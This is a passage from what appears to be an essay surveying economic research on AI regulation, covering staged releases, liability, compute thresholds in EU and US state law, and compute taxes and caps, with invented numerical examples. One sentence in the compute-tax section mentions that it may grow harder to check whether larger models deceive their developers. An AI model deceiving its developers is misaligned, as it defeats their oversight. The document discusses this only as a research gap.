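*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) is more favourable to liability. It models how a society should divide its research between technological paths when some may prove harmful, and finds that liability after the harm does better than restrictions in advance in many scenarios. Liability has the advantage of responding to information that nobody had when the developer made its choice. Guerreiro and colleagues say their results differ from Gans's because the developers in their model hold private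 and varying beliefs. The ranking of the two approaches may therefore depend on whether developers are as worried as regulators.

### Regulatory sandboxes

Governments already run small supervised trials of new products, which they call regulatory sandboxes. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority introduced them for financial products in 2015, and according to Guerreiro and colleagues more than 50 regulators have followed. The US and German transport authorities run similar programmes for self-driving vehicles. The EU's AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes for AI.

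Most of these schemes are voluntary, unlike the two-stage rule that Guerreiro and colleagues recommend, under which a developer with a risky system must test it and may not release it afterwards without permission. Firms enter the schemes because they gain something. The Financial Conduct Authority, for example, described its sandbox as a "safe space" where firms could test products without immediately facing all the normal regulatory consequences. The EU requires its member states to offer sandboxes, but it does not require every developer of a risky system to use one.

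Guerreiro and colleagues describe the European approach as close to their rule. They describe the American approach, which relies more on liability after harm occurs, as better suited to cases where developers know more about the risks than regulators do. They do not test either claim against data.

In April 2026, the AI developer Anthropic ran a voluntary trial called Project Glasswing, giving restricted access to its Claude Mythos model to learn about the risks before a wider release. Guerreiro and colleagues cite this trial and say that people had often found it implausible that a firm would limit its own sales for this reason. The trial supports their prediction that developers sometimes test without an order, but it cannot show whether the test was the right size. Their economic model predicts that unregulated developers will test on too many people or skip the test.

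### Whether the regulator is right, and what a small test can show

The two-stage rule is optimal under the planner's beliefs, which Guerreiro and colleagues use to measure welfare. If the developer is right about the 20% chance of harm, the first table shows that a compulsory test lowers the expected gain from $12m to $8.04m. If society is right, the test raises it from zero to $4.95m. The regulator can choose correctly without a precise estimate, because the test is better than an immediate release whenever the chance of harm is above one third, the point at which expected harm exceeds the $10 of value. But when estimates differ by a factor of 100, a regulator could easily misjudge whether the chance is above one third.

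A developer's lower estimate might also reflect better evidence, such as the results of its internal tests. A sensible regulator would then lower its own estimate. The model rules this out by assuming that the two sides simply disagree.

The rule also requires developers to be at least as optimistic as society. A developer more worried than the regulator might test on fewer people than the quota allows, and a limit on sales can't make it sell more. This is probably a minor problem, because a regulator that worries about harm will rarely object that a developer is too careful.

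The assumption that a small test reveals large harms matters more. In the example, 10,000 testers were enough. But if the average harm of $30 per user came from one user in 100,000 who did $3m of damage, a test on 10,000 people would miss a harmful system about nine times in ten. A test on 300,000 people would detect it 95% of the time and still be worth about $3m to society after its costs. If the harm came from one user in ten million, even a release to a million people would probably not reveal it.

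Some harms do not appear when only a small group uses a system. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that harm rises in proportion to the number of users, which suits fraud better than political polarisation or a market crash caused by too many traders following the same system. A criminal who would misuse the system is also unlikely to be among the invited testers, so companies hire experts to look for dangerous uses, a practice called red-teaming. Guerreiro and colleagues mention red-teaming but leave it out of their model for simplicity.

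They also leave out the fixed cost of running a test. In the example, the knowledge was worth $5m because a million people were waiting to use the product. With only 1,000 potential users, the same knowledge would be worth $5,000, and a compulsory test with a higher fixed cost would keep a probably useful product off the market. Guerreiro and colleagues note that with fixed costs some systems would be neither tested nor released.

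Finally, the regulator must be able to order a withdrawal that works. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall trained weights after publishing them. Guerreiro and colleagues treat an irreversible release as a special case in which the second period doesn't matter. In that case, the best rule is to allow or forbid the release at the start, using the planner's condition. This is too pessimistic about testing. Even if a release can't be undone for the people who already have the system, the regulator may still learn from it whether to let anyone else have it.

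### Limits on developers who learn in private

In a 2024 preprint, the MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo assume from the start that society cannot undo a technology. Their regulator also has a harder problem, because it doesn't know what the laboratory will privately learn while developing the technology, how quickly, or whether it will learn anything. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule that does best if the laboratory learns in whatever way is worst for society.

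The regulator's best policy is to charge a fixed fee for risky research, with no further tax on each step, and to set a fixed limit that the laboratory may not cross. Below the limit, the laboratory stops only if it receives bad news, because it pays no tax on the next step. Since the laboratory is keener on the technology than society is, news bad enough to make it stop would also make the regulator want to stop. A tax on each step could make the laboratory stop when society would want it to continue.

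The limit protects society from what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. Suppose a laboratory is 80% confident that its technology is safe and will continue unless its confidence falls below that level, while society would want to be 95% confident. If the technology is dangerous, each stage of research has a 10% chance of producing a warning. After one stage without a warning, the laboratory's confidence rises to about 82%, and after ten to about 92%. The laboratory is right to become more confident, and it continues every time. A regulator applying society's threshold to the same evidence would have stopped it before every stage.

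Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that without a fixed limit, the damage from weak optimism can be arbitrarily large. In the worst case under a tax on each step, the laboratory learns nothing for a while and then receives just enough reassurance to keep going. They think this pattern is natural for technologies whose harms are rare and extreme, because every period without a disaster looks like good news.

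A limit that never moved would also block safe technologies. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that if the regulator learns too, it should raise or lower the limit as its own confidence changes, rather than in response to the laboratory's claims. How quickly a safe technology can advance therefore depends on how quickly the regulator's staff can understand it, and a regulator without expertise would have to keep the original limit.

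*Technology Speed Limits*, a June 2026 preprint by Koh and Sanguanmoo, combines learning by use with learning by waiting. Some side effects become visible only after enough people have used a technology for long enough. A developer that released a system to 10,000 people on Monday and to a million on Tuesday would learn nothing from the first release. The best rule in the preprint is therefore an adaptive speed limit, under which the regulator caps how far the technology may advance in each period and adjusts the cap as evidence arrives.

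The earlier example shows why the pace of release matters when nobody can withdraw the system. Suppose that each person's use is worth $10 a year and does either $0 or $30 of harm a year, with equal probability, and that the harm becomes visible only after a year. If the developer releases the system to a million people at once, the expected loss is $5m in each of two years. If the developer limits the first year to 10,000 people, the expected loss that year is $50,000. In the second year, if the system is safe, everyone receives it, for a gain of $10m. If it is harmful, the first 10,000 users continue to use it, for a net loss of $200,000. The expected total over the two years is a gain of $4.85m, almost as much as when the developer could withdraw the system.

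A laboratory may choose to go more slowly than the cap allows, because it also wants to learn more before proceeding. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this never leaves society worse off than if the laboratory had gone as fast as the cap allowed. In their model, the laboratory always has relatively more to gain from success or less to lose from failure than society does, so any good reason for the laboratory to wait is also a good reason for society.

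Koh and Sanguanmoo also ask whether the regulator would follow its own rule. A regulator that announces a strict limit may later prefer a looser one, and a laboratory that expects this may change its behaviour now to influence the next decision. They prove that among the rules with the best guaranteed result, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have a reason to abandon. This is useful for an agency that cannot bind its successors. The result does not cover political pressure, because the regulator in the model always wants what is best for society.

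Slower progress also gives people time to develop safeguards. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their result still holds if a dangerous technology can become safe over time and is less likely to do so at a larger scale. They do not say how fast AI should advance. They think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, and that AI may still be some distance from needing a limit. Their model has only one laboratory, so it does not cover races between competitors.

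### Early access for defenders

In all these models, the first period produces information. A limited release can also give people time to protect themselves. An AI model that finds weaknesses in software helps both software owners who want to repair them and criminals who want to exploit them, so it matters who gets access first.

*Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), an August working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, models a bank and an attacker who both search the bank's software for unknown weaknesses. The bank repairs those it finds, but the attacker needs only one to cause a breach. A government can give the bank a defensive window, a period when the bank has the AI model and the attacker doesn't. The government also decides how much of the harm from a breach the bank must pay for, which determines how hard the bank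 works during the window.

In the examples with judgment-proof developers, paying for less than the full harm always led to too little care. Here, though, Gans finds that partial liability can be best, even with a window, because the attacker reacts. If the attacker expects the bank to repair its software quickly, it hurries to find a weakness first. The bank's extra spending can then exceed the harm it prevents.

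In a hypothetical example, a breach would do $100m of harm to the bank's customers. The bank can spend $10m or $16m on repairs, and the attacker can search at a normal pace or hurry.

| Bank's spending on repairs | Chance of a breach, normal pace | Chance of a breach, hurried attacker |
|---|---|---|
| $10m | 20% | 24% |
| $16m | 10% | 16% |

If the bank must pay for half of the harm, it spends $10m, because spending another $6m would save it only $5m in expected damages. The attacker has no reason to hurry, and the total expected cost to society is $30m. If the bank must pay for all of the harm, it spends $16m. This makes the attacker hurry, so the chance of a breach is 16% and the total expected cost is $32m, which is $2m more than under half liability.

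If the window is long enough, the bank finishes its repairs before the attacker can start, and hurrying no longer helps the attacker. With full liability, the bank then spends $16m, the chance of a breach is 10%, and the total cost falls to $26m. Gans finds that the optimal level of liability never falls as the window lengthens, and that full liability is optimal once the window is long enough.

The window also makes everyone else wait for a useful model. If the delay costs other users $3m in the example, the window with full liability is still the best choice, with a total cost of $29m. If the delay costs them $5m, the total rises to $31m, and it is better to release the model immediately and make the bank pay for half of the harm. In Gans's model, the government can also choose a shorter window with partial liability, or withhold the model from everyone. The case for both a shorter window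 and weaker liability is stronger when general access is more valuable.

These results apply to a bank whose software initially has few weaknesses, and the economic model has only one bank and one attacker. In practice, a government would find it hard to know how attackers respond to repairs, and if it overestimated their response, it would penalize careless banks too little. Gans also considers AI models that make both sides better at searching for weaknesses. Such models make staged access worthwhile in more situations, but the exclusive window need not be longer, presumably because the bank also finds its own weaknesses faster.

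## Rules triggered by the amount of training compute

Compulsory tests and staged releases cost money for every model they cover, and most AI models do little harm, so a regulator has to choose which models to examine before anyone has examined them. Several governments have based that choice on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. Unlike a cap, it lets developers use any amount of compute if they accept the duties.

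Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip used to train AI, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations (FLOP) in a week at full speed. At that rate, a developer would need about 5,300 chips for ten weeks to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in EU law, and ten times as many to reach 10²⁶, the threshold the US government chose in 2023.

### Thresholds in law at the end of 2026

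The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattack. Developers of smaller general-purpose models have lighter duties, such as writing technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data.

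The EU's compute threshold is only a default. The Commission can also consider other measures, such as whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*). A scientific panel can alert the Commission to risky models below the threshold.

These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to impose fines a year later. The amendments of July 2026 delayed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI but left the duties on general-purpose models in place, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. In late August, the Commission asked more than 30 companies about their safety measures, and in October it was still reviewing the replies, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Such a request does not imply that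 a company broke the law.

The United States had a compute threshold for less than 15 months. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Their developers had to tell the government about their training plans, report how they protected the model's weights, and share red-teaming results. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025, according to the law journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that no publicly known model had exceeded the threshold by the end of December 2024. The threshold therefore probably never applied to any model.

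Nothing comprehensive has replaced it at the federal level, as Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) confirmed in October. Three states have passed their own laws:

- **California.** The law known as SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500m in annual revenue, which must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident.
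- **New York.** The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that it covers frontier developers with more than $500m in annual revenue, which must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Penalties reach $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones.
- **Illinois.** SB 315 also starts in 2027, with similar requirements. It adds annual independent audits, which begin in 2028 according to Tam, in *United States*.

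Congress could still override these laws. A draft House bill from June 2026 would bar states for three years from enforcing laws aimed at AI model development, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The federal proposals that Tam reviewed in November had not become law. All three state laws already let developers meet some duties by complying with equivalent federal standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026).

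### A threshold as a screening test

A compute threshold, like a medical screening test, can flag a harmless model or miss a dangerous one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that developers are about to release 40 models, of which eight are dangerous. Complying with the law costs $5m per model, and applying the law to a dangerous model prevents $30m of harm.

| Threshold | Models covered | Dangerous models covered | Harm avoided | Compliance cost | Net value |
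|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (law covers every model) | 40 | 8 | $240m | $200m | $40m |
| Low | 30 | 8 | $240m | $150m | $90m |
| Middle | 15 | 6 | $180m | $75m | $105m |
| High | 6 | 4 | $120m | $30m | $90m |

A perfect test would cover only the eight dangerous models, for a net value of $200m. The law wastes $5m on each harmless model it covers and loses $25m on each dangerous model it misses. The low threshold covers 22 harmless models, which wastes $110m. The high threshold covers only two harmless models but misses four dangerous ones, for the same total loss of $110m. The middle threshold loses $95m through a mix of both errors.

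The regulator should keep lowering the threshold as long as more than one in six of the models this adds is dangerous, because $5m is a sixth of $30m. Moving from the high threshold to the middle one is worthwhile because two of the nine added models are dangerous. Moving on to the low threshold isn't, because only two of the 15 added models are dangerous.

The best threshold therefore depends on the duties attached to it. If compliance cost only $1m per model, the low threshold would be worth $210m and the middle one $165m. This suggests attaching lighter duties to lower thresholds, but the EU required evaluations and risk reduction at a threshold ten times lower than the one at which the 2023 US order mainly required reports. Both choices can be right only if lawmakers had different views of the harm or the cost.

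Heim and Koessler propose that crossing the threshold should first oblige a developer to notify the regulator and evaluate the model, and that the results should help decide which safeguards it needs. If, in the example, evaluation costs $1m for each covered model and only the dangerous ones need a further $4m of safeguards, the low threshold is worth $178m, the middle one $141m and the high one $98m. Even if the evaluations failed to spot two of the eight dangerous models, the low threshold would be worth $126m, more than any threshold in the table. Cheap evaluation makes the choice of threshold matter less, which is probably the best argument for using compute in this way.

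### How many models cross the lines, and how well compute tracks capability

Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20 models above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024, using a database from the research group Epoch AI. That count is almost certainly out of date. According to Heim and Koessler, the compute used to train leading models has grown about fourfold each year, or tenfold in about 20 months. If the developers of those 20 models all kept pace, their newest models would have passed 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2026, though shortages of chips or money could have slowed some of them.

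*The Role of Compute Thresholds* describes a smooth and consistent relationship between training compute and loss, a measure of how many errors a model makes in its predictions. The relationship between compute and useful abilities is more erratic. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic, and performance then jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP of training compute. Some researchers think that such jumps come from scoring answers as simply right or wrong, which hides gradual improvement. A regulator may still care about that kind of score, because a model that almost designs a working weapon is much less dangerous than one that does.

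Training compute is only an indirect measure of risk, because risk also depends on who uses the model and how. Bommasani and colleagues point out that compute does not reflect how a developer distributes a model or how widely people adopt it. The amount of compute used also varies widely with the kind of data a model handles, so a small model that predicts the behaviour of viruses could be more dangerous than a large one that generates video.

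Training methods have also changed since lawmakers set the first thresholds. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, describes OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that uses extra computation to reason before it answers. It outperformed other leading models in mathematics and coding. A few months later, OpenAI's smaller o3-mini matched it in both subjects, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think o3-mini's training is unlikely to have exceeded 10²⁶ operations.

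Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. By 2025, industry observers put the later stages at 10% to 20% of training compute, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, and many expected the share to rise. This weakens the part of Heim and Koessler's proposal that would have regulators count only pre-training, which they justified on the grounds that fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total. The EU's approach of counting everything before release now looks sounder, although it is harder to apply.

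### Why a fixed line goes out of date

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites research finding that these improvements were equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months. If that pace continued after June 2024, when the EU adopted the AI Act, a capability that took 10²⁵ FLOP then would take about 10²⁴ by the end of 2026. The Act's threshold would still be 10²⁵ FLOP, but a model trained with slightly less would be as capable as one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024.

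If efficiency gains in the example allowed some developers to build dangerous models with less compute, the three thresholds would still cover 30, 15 and six models, but fewer of those models would be dangerous.

| Threshold | Dangerous models covered before | Net value before | Dangerous models covered after | Net value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (law covers every model) | 8 | $40m | 8 | $40m |
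| Low | 8 | $90m | 6 | $30m |
| Middle | 6 | $105m | 3 | $15m |
| High | 4 | $90m | 1 | $0 |

The low line is now better than the middle one, but covering every model is better than either. One in five of the models above the low and middle lines is dangerous, the same share as among all 40 models, so compute no longer helps the regulator identify dangerous models. Moving the line cannot fix that, so the regulator would need a different test.

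This is an extreme case. Efficiency gains also help developers who train very large models, so the largest models of any year may still be the most capable. Heim and Koessler expect the link between a given amount of compute and a given risk to weaken gradually.

They also see reasons to raise the threshold. As computing gets cheaper, smaller organisations cross a fixed threshold and have to comply, and the regulator may learn that the models just above it are safe. Whether to raise or lower the threshold depends on what makes a model dangerous, and a single threshold cannot address both of the main possibilities. If the danger begins at a fixed level of ability, such as being able to guide an amateur through making a pathogen, the threshold should fall as that ability takes less compute to reach. If the danger comes mainly from new abilities that nobody has studied, the threshold should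 rise with the training compute of the largest models.

### Staying below the line

The table assumes that developers train the same models whatever the law requires. An economic analysis also has to include how they respond to the law, because a developer will avoid a threshold if that costs less than complying.

A developer's simplest response to the rule is to stop training just below the line. One that planned to use 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP could use slightly less than 10²⁵ and give up little performance. In the example, it would do this if the weaker model reduced its earnings by less than $5m. Suppose that developers do this with three of the 15 models above the middle line, and that one of the three is dangerous. The law then covers 12 models, five of them dangerous, and its net value falls from $105m to $90m. Heim and Koessler reply that cutting compute generally makes a model less capable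 and therefore less risky. This holds when a developer simply stops early, but other techniques reduce training compute without reducing capability.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate how much compute several of these techniques save.

| Technique | How it works | Estimated saving in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse, including distillation | A new model learns from one that already exists | Up to about 10 times |
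| Expansion | The developer enlarges a trained model and continues training it | 20% to 76% |
| More inference | The finished model does more computation for each answer | About 100 times, for 100 to 1,000 times more computation per answer |

These estimates are rough because the experiments behind them had other purposes, but some of the savings are large compared with the gaps between legal thresholds. With a tenfold saving, a model that would take 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train from scratch would take 5 × 10²⁴, half the EU threshold. Neither the EU Act nor the 2023 US order settled whether the compute used to train the original model counts if that model was below the threshold. If it does not count, a developer could build each new model from the previous one without ever crossing the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators allow for a saving of up to ten times when they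 assess a reused model.

Fine-tuning raised a similar question under the US order. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest counting fine-tuning compute once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, because at about that level fine-tuning measurably improves general performance. SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated a covered model as new after 3 × 10²⁵ operations of fine-tuning costing more than $10m.

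A developer can also split the work between many small models. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a system of hundreds of small models working in parallel is safer than one large model just because each took less compute to train. A rule that applies a compute threshold to each model separately would not cover such a system if every model were below the threshold.

Doing more computation at inference, when the model answers a question, is an expensive way to avoid a law. If an ordinary answer costs a tenth of a cent, 100 million answers cost $100,000. With 100 times more computation per answer, they would cost $10m, twice the cost of complying in the example. Developers have moved compute to inference anyway, because it improves their products. The effect on the regulator is the same as if they were deliberately avoiding the law, and penalties for evasion would not prevent the shift.

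Pistillo and Villalobos would count inference compute toward the threshold. But nobody knows before training how much compute users will later request, and one of the main reasons to base a threshold on compute is that it can be measured early.

Developers and officials can also dispute each extra item included in the compute count. Ball and Ramakrishnan list examples including failed training runs that a developer restarts, compute that one model uses to produce training data for another, and models that keep learning after release. If two states counted these differently, the same model could fall above the threshold in one and below it in the other.

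### A first filter, or the wrong measure

Sara Hooker's 2024 paper *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* is the critique that defenders of thresholds most often answer. Hooker doubts that compute is a good proxy for risk and expects any fixed threshold to become obsolete quickly, partly because many techniques improve a model without using more training compute. Heim and Koessler concede that compute is a crude proxy but argue that Hooker misjudges the purpose of a threshold, which is to select models for a closer examination that then determines what the developer must do.

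The example suggests that both are right about different laws. If crossing the line triggers $5m of duties, the efficiency gains cut the value of the low line from $90m to $30m. If it triggers only a $1m evaluation, with safeguards for models found to be dangerous, the value falls from $178m to $126m. Hooker's objection is therefore strongest against a law that attaches expensive requirements to the compute threshold itself. Even a threshold that triggers only an evaluation loses its purpose if compute stops predicting danger, because evaluating all 40 models would then be worth more, at $168m. In reality there are far more than 40 models, and a regulator could not evaluate them all.

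Bommasani and colleagues examined the alternatives in a report for California. Governor Gavin Newsom had requested it in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. In his veto message, he asked whether a law should depend on a model's cost and number of computations or on its actual risks. The report describes four kinds of threshold and several practical difficulties with each.

| What the threshold measures | Example | When it is known | Main difficulty |
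|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | Before training | Misses small firms with powerful models and catches large firms that only experiment with AI |
| The cost of the model | Training compute | Before training | Predicts risk poorly |
| The model itself | Score on a test of hacking ability | After training | Experts do not agree on which tests to trust |
| The model's impact | Number of commercial users | After release | The developer may not know, especially if anyone can download the model |

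Bommasani and colleagues conclude that regulators should not use training compute alone, and that it may work best as an initial filter if they use it at all. This is close to Heim and Koessler's position, but much less enthusiastic in tone. In principle, Bommasani and colleagues prefer thresholds based on tested risk or actual impact, but they accept that neither is ready. They also warn against letting companies decide for themselves whether a law covers them, which led to widespread non-compliance with an earlier New York law on AI. The registration portal New York has opened for the RAISE Act may help, although companies still have to register on their own initiative.

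Another drawback of thresholds based on test results, Ball and Ramakrishnan argue, is that they discourage developers from looking for danger, as the threat of lawsuits does. Thresholds based on training compute avoid this problem because a developer has to use compute to train a model and gains nothing by not knowing how much it used.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, also defend compute and cost thresholds. They argue more broadly that waiting for strong evidence of harm can make that evidence harder to obtain, so early rules should aim to produce it. On this view, the example undervalues a threshold because it counts the harm avoided but not what the regulator learns.

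### Regulating the firm instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the companies that build the most advanced models instead of trying to identify which models are dangerous. Their sample law applies to any developer that spent more than $1bn on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They do not choose among the possible duties, which range from publishing safety information to undergoing inspections like those at nuclear plants.

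A firm-based rule can cover risks that are not tied to any one model. For example, a developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, fail to notice that an employee is sabotaging its safety systems, or use a powerful model internally without ever releasing it. A firm-based rule also removes the need to decide what counts as a new model. A company could report at regular intervals on the capabilities it has found in any of its systems, instead of reporting on each release.

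The incentives are different too. A company that already spends well over $1bn gains nothing by keeping a particular model small, so it has no reason to distort its training. Only companies close to the line have a reason to hold back, and the duties would cost them little compared with their size. Even $5m is only half of one per cent of $1bn. One weakness of the sample wording is that safety research could count towards the total. A company just below the line might then cut safety research to stay there, although the duties would have to be expensive to make that worthwhile.

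A company could also split its spending between several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts already know how to handle this in banking, bankruptcy and labour law, and that only a few companies would be in a position to try. This answer is better than the one model-based rules have for distillation, because accountants can trace common ownership more easily than engineers can trace what one model learned from another.

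The larger problem is that a small company could build a dangerous model. Bommasani and colleagues caution against general tests of company size for this reason, and cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with an influential model. They have in mind measures such as headcount. A test of spending on AI is more precise, but it would still miss a developer that built a dangerous model cheaply. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that rules for large firms will not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread widely, and say that they have no very good answer for the other firms. They would still want the rules because the largest developers would pose risks of their own.

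California's law combines the two approaches, since its heaviest duties apply only to companies with both a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500m. The compute test excludes large companies that only use AI, and the revenue test excludes start-ups. The combination is also easier to avoid than either test alone, because a company only has to fall below one of the lines. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention rules that cover a firm if it meets either test, which would close that gap but cover more harmless companies. The choice is still partly open. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, lists which companies to cover among the design decisions facing California.

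### What nobody has measured

The screening example depends most on the shares of dangerous models above and below each line, and there appears to be no published estimate of either. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that no finding in machine learning research shows that models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations are especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Heim and Koessler also describe the risk at different levels of compute as highly uncertain. Supporters of SB 1047 mostly defended the 10²⁶ threshold as a rough way to capture the next generation of models. Nobody can therefore say whether the EU's line or California's is closer to the best one.

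Avoidance has not been measured either. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate how much compute developers could save, not how many developers have changed their plans because of a law. Economists who study taxes look for an unusual number of people reporting incomes just below the point where a higher rate begins. Researchers could likewise look for an unusual number of models just below 10²⁵ FLOP, but they would need accurate figures, and outsiders often have to estimate a model's training compute because the developer does not publish it. An estimate that could be wrong by a factor of two cannot show whether a developer stopped 5% short of the threshold.

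The state laws should produce some of the missing evidence. Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to learn about AI risks before lawmakers commit to stricter rules, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The required reports may show that many models above the compute threshold are harmless, which would be a reason to raise it. But they will provide much less evidence about dangerous models below it, because the developers of those models don't have to report.

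## Taxing compute, capping it or selling permits for it

Taxes on compute, caps on it and limited supplies of permits are meant to reduce how much compute developers use, unlike compute thresholds. Governments might use them to save energy, raise revenue or make AI safer. Safety is the hardest of these aims to analyse, because when compute is expensive, a developer may cut its safety work along with everything else.

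### When expensive compute makes developers safer

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) study this problem in the preprint *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*. In their model, developers race for a prize that only one can win, and a disaster hurts all of them. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely. If Xp is the compute it spends on performance and Xs the compute it spends on safety, its performance p and safety s are

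p = B·Xp^β

s = A·Xs^α / p^θ

A and B measure how productive the developer is at each task. Using 1% more compute for performance raises p by β%, and using 1% more for safety raises s by α%. The exponent θ measures the trade-off between performance and safety, with each 1% of extra performance lowering s by θ%. The variable s is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster, so s = 19 means odds of 19 to 1, or a 95% chance of no disaster.

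Jensen and colleagues find that when developers are identical, a higher price of compute makes a disaster less likely if and only if θ > α/β. Suppose a developer doubles both kinds of compute. Its safety is multiplied by 2^(α − θβ), which is below one when θβ is larger than α. In that case, growth makes its system more dangerous even though safety work grows just as fast, so a higher price makes developers safer by making them all shrink. If θβ is smaller than α, a higher price makes a disaster more likely, because the harm from cutting safety work outweighs the benefit of slowing the race.

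Suppose two identical developers each have a 5% chance of causing a disaster, and each would lose as much from a disaster as winning is worth. Let α and β both be one half, so the critical value of θ is 1. If the price of compute doubles, both developers buy about half as much. In the model, the chance of at least one disaster then falls from 9.8% to 9.0% if θ = 1.5, but rises to 10.9% if θ = 0.5.

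Nobody knows which case describes frontier AI. Jensen and colleagues say there is far less research on how safety improves with compute than on how performance does. The answer may also vary with the type of risk. As models get larger, it might become easier to teach them to refuse insulting requests but harder to check whether they are deceiving their developers.

The model also measures success only by the chance of avoiding a disaster. It leaves out what users gain from better AI, so it cannot show whether cutting the risk from 9.8% to 9.0% is worth halving the compute developers use.

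### Cheap compute for one developer

A government could also make compute cheaper for a chosen developer, for example by paying part of its cloud bill. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough discount for one developer can make a disaster almost impossible, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can use its compute for safety. A small discount can make a disaster more likely, because it helps the developer race while its rivals can still compete. The result for large discounts depends on the prize being fixed. If a better system brought a larger prize even without rivals, the developer might keep putting compute into performance.

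Which developer a government should subsidise, if any, can depend on how strong the trade-off between safety and performance is. In one simulation, one developer is twice as productive as its rival, and the subsidy halves the price of compute. If either developer can cause a disaster and the trade-off is moderately strong, subsidising the more productive one gives the best result, because a bigger lead reduces the pressure to cut corners. If the trade-off is weak, subsidising the less productive developer is better than subsidising the more productive one. If it is very strong, the government should subsidise neither.

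Subsidising the more careful developer can backfire. If that developer is more careful because it fears a disaster more, subsidising its rival is often safer. Once ahead, the less careful developer feels less pressure to take risks, and the careful one is unwilling to sacrifice much safety to catch up. Subsidising the careful developer instead pushes its rival to take more risks. Jensen and colleagues find a clear case for subsidising the careful developer only when the winner of the race alone can cause a disaster and the less careful developer believes that safety is extremely easy.

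They solved the model on a computer for many combinations of values and found that each result held. They did not prove the results mathematically, so an untested combination could be an exception.

### A tax and a cap with the same information

Suppose a government has decided that compute does harm and wants to reduce its use. Weitzman's rule favours a price when each extra unit does about the same harm, and a limit when the harm from each extra unit rises sharply. For example, let the Qth unit of compute be worth $(100 − Q)m to developers, plus or minus $20m with equal chance. Each unit does $40m of harm to others. The government must set its policy before it knows which way demand has shifted.

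The best amount of compute is 40 units when demand is low and 80 when it is high. A tax of $40m per unit produces exactly those amounts. A cap of 60 units allows 20 too many when demand is low and 20 too few when it is high, and either mistake costs $200m. Suppose a catastrophe costing $1bn follows if developers use more than 70 units. The table shows how far each policy falls short of the best outcome without a catastrophe.

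| Policy | Units used, low demand | Units used, high demand | Average loss, steady harm | Average loss, catastrophe above 70 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax of $40m | 40 | 80 | $0 | $500m |
| Cap of 60 units | 60 | 60 | $200m | $200m |
| Tax of $50m | 30 | 70 | $50m | $50m |
| Tax of $40m and cap of 70 units | 40 | 70 | $25m | $25m |

The simple tax does best when harm is steady, but allows the catastrophe half the time. A tax of $50m avoids the catastrophe by limiting developers to 70 units, but this works only because the government knows how high demand can go. If demand shifted by $30m instead of $20m, developers would use 80 units under the same tax. Combining the $40m tax with a cap of 70 units stops developers from exceeding that limit however high demand rises, and the tax prevents waste when demand is low.

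A government can enforce the cap of 60 by selling 60 permits that developers may trade, so the permits go to the developers who value compute most. Each permit would sell for $20m when demand is low and $60m when it is high. The government would raise $2.4bn on average, the same as from the $40m tax, though the amount would vary more. If it gave the permits away, developers would use the same amount of compute and the government would raise nothing.

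### What the 2026 proposals are for

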